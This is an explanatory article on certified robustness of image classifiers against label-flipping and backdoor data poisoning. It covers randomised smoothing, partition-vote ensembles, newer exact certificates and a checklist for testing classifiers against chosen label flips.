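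Given these points, the remaining threat comes mainly from attackers who can choose which labels to flip and want to affect a small group of inputs or plant a backdoor. Against them, a defender needs evidence other than tolerance of random labels.

### Using random noise to get a guarantee

A robustness certificate gives a number *r* for one test input and guarantees that changing any *r* or fewer training labels cannot change the prediction, so the defender doesn't need to know which labels the attacker changed. Running attacks cannot provide this guarantee, because a failed attack doesn't rule out a stronger one that would succeed. Certified accuracy at *r* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least *r*. The largest valid *r* can be hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding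 the smallest number of label changes that alters a linear classifier's prediction is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain certificates by adding label noise on purpose, a technique called randomised smoothing. In principle, the defender flips each training label with probability *q*, trains a classifier and records its answer for the test input. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer over many such random draws. Let *p* be the probability that a single draw gives this answer.

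If an attacker has changed *r* labels, the noisy label sets come from a slightly different distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is

*r*(1 − 2*q*) log((1 − *q*)/*q*).

When *q* is close to 1/2, the noisy labels hardly depend on the original ones, so the attacker's changes make little difference. If the winning class also has a large lead, the vote cannot change. For two classes, the prediction is safe as long as

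*r* ≤ log(1/(4*p*(1 − *p*))) / [2(1 − 2*q*) log((1 − *q*)/*q*)].

The formula converts tolerance of random flips into a guarantee against chosen ones. These are the certified flips for a few values:

| Labels flipped at random | Same answer in 99% of draws | Same answer in 99.9% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 19 | 34 |
| 45% | 80 | 137 |

If 99% of training runs give a test picture the same answer, with 12% of the labels flipped at random in each run, the majority vote is guaranteed to withstand only one flip chosen by an attacker. Tolerating much heavier noise gives a larger guarantee, but even 80 flips is only 0.16% of 50,000 labels. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a network trained once on the original labels doesn't have it.

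Estimating *p* also takes many training runs. To be 95% confident that *p* is at least 99%, a defender needs about 300 runs that all give the same answer, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. Certifying 175 flips with *q* = 12% would require the probability of a different answer to be below about 10⁻²³⁰, which no feasible number of runs could establish.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the probability of each answer with a formula instead of sampling and training repeatedly. For CIFAR-10, they computed the features with a network trained without labels, so a label-flipping attacker cannot influence them.

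With 12% noise on CIFAR-10, half the test pictures were correctly classified and certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. On Dogfish, 81.3% were certified against 23 flips. The protection reduced accuracy somewhat. In distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

### Voting among networks with separate labels

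Levine and Feizi obtained larger certificates by splitting the training labels into *k* partitions and training one classifier on each. The final answer is the class with the most votes. Each label belongs to one partition, so a flip can change at most one vote. They assign pictures to partitions by sorting them by their pixels, without using the labels, so an attacker cannot move a picture to another partition by relabelling it.

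Suppose 800 of 1,000 classifiers vote "truck" for a picture and 99 vote "automobile". At worst, each flip moves one vote from "truck" to "automobile", which reduces the lead by two. After 350 flips the vote is 450 to 449, and the answer is still "truck". With *k* classifiers, a certificate of this kind can't cover more than *k*/2 flips.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. All the classifiers share features that a network learned from the unlabelled pictures.

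| Partitions | Labels per classifier | Flips certified for half the test pictures | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one classifier | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% | 47 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 124 | 90.33% | 86.25% | 108 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% | 330 minutes |

Each total time is the reported time per partition multiplied by the number of partitions. The totals exclude the time to train the shared features, which are trained only once. A defender can train the classifiers in parallel.

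Accuracy falls only slightly as the number of partitions grows, because it depends mostly on the shared features. When the attacker could also insert or remove pictures, the features were no longer safe to share. The best result then certified half the test pictures against nine insertions or removals, and the vote was only 70% accurate.

The size of the certificate depends on the task. For telling ones from sevens, a specialised version kept 95.5% certified accuracy after 5,952 flips in a training set of 13,007, probably because the two digits are easy to separate without labels. On CIFAR-10, the largest median certificate covers 0.8% of the labels, or about 400 flips. That is fewer than the 1,000 flips in FLIP's main experiment, but more than the 300 FLIP needed for one of its triggers.

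Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured training and classification times on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, using narrower networks as the number of partitions grew. Sixteen networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, against 5.3 hours for one large network, but classifying new pictures took about six to eight times as long. With 16 partitions, a certificate can cover at most eight flips in a training set of 1.28 million pictures. Wang and Feizi note that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger alone does not fool a system trained on clean data.

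### Newer certificates

Partition voting assumes that one flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote, which is too pessimistic for a classifier trained on thousands of labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* calculates how many flips each classifier needs, then finds the fewest flips that could change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, with the same type of classifier, the median certificate was 219 flips for ten partitions and 173 for 1,000. These figures aren't directly comparable with Levine and Feizi's 392, because the classifiers differ and the newer median counts only correctly classified pictures.

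The 2026 certification paper also tested a single model with no partitions, which kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips (2% of the labels). Levine and Feizi's vote could not certify anything beyond 500 flips. But the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The CIFAR-10 model also had just one hidden layer, with no non-linear step, on top of features learned without labels, so it is much closer to a linear classifier than to a ResNet trained end to end.

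Other recent certificates cover a wider range of attacks. Rose and Oprea (2026) train on random subsets of the data and add noise to the inputs and labels. Their paper, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, covers an attacker who changes training inputs, training labels and the test input together, as a conventional backdoor attack does. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends label certificates to networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

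### Testing a classifier against chosen flips

Most deployed networks have no useful certificate, so developers also need to test them with attacks. A sound test would include these steps:

1. **State the attacker's budget and knowledge.** Give the budget as a number of wrong labels, and say whether the attacker has the full training set and knows the network's design.
2. **Compare chosen flips with the same number of random flips.** The chosen flips should include a relabelled group of similar pictures, an attack on overall accuracy such as BadLabel, and a backdoor such as FLIP. If the developer uses a defence, at least one attack should try to evade it, as Dey and Islam did.
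3. **Measure accuracy for each class and for small groups.** A group with only 20 test pictures is too small. Even if the classifier gets all 20 right, its true error rate on that group could be as high as 14%. With 300 pictures and no errors, the limit falls to about 1%.
4. **Test triggered pictures separately.** Report how often they receive the attacker's class, and compare this with a network trained on correct labels, which may also confuse some of them.
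5. **Repeat the training and fix the stopping rule in advance.** Several runs show how much accuracy varies by chance. Choosing the best epoch with correctly labelled test pictures would make the classifier look more robust than it is.
6. **Report attacks and certificates separately.** A successful attack shows that a certain number of flips is enough to change a prediction, and a certificate shows that a certain number is not. The true threshold lies between them, and a wide gap means that the test has not settled how robust the classifier is.
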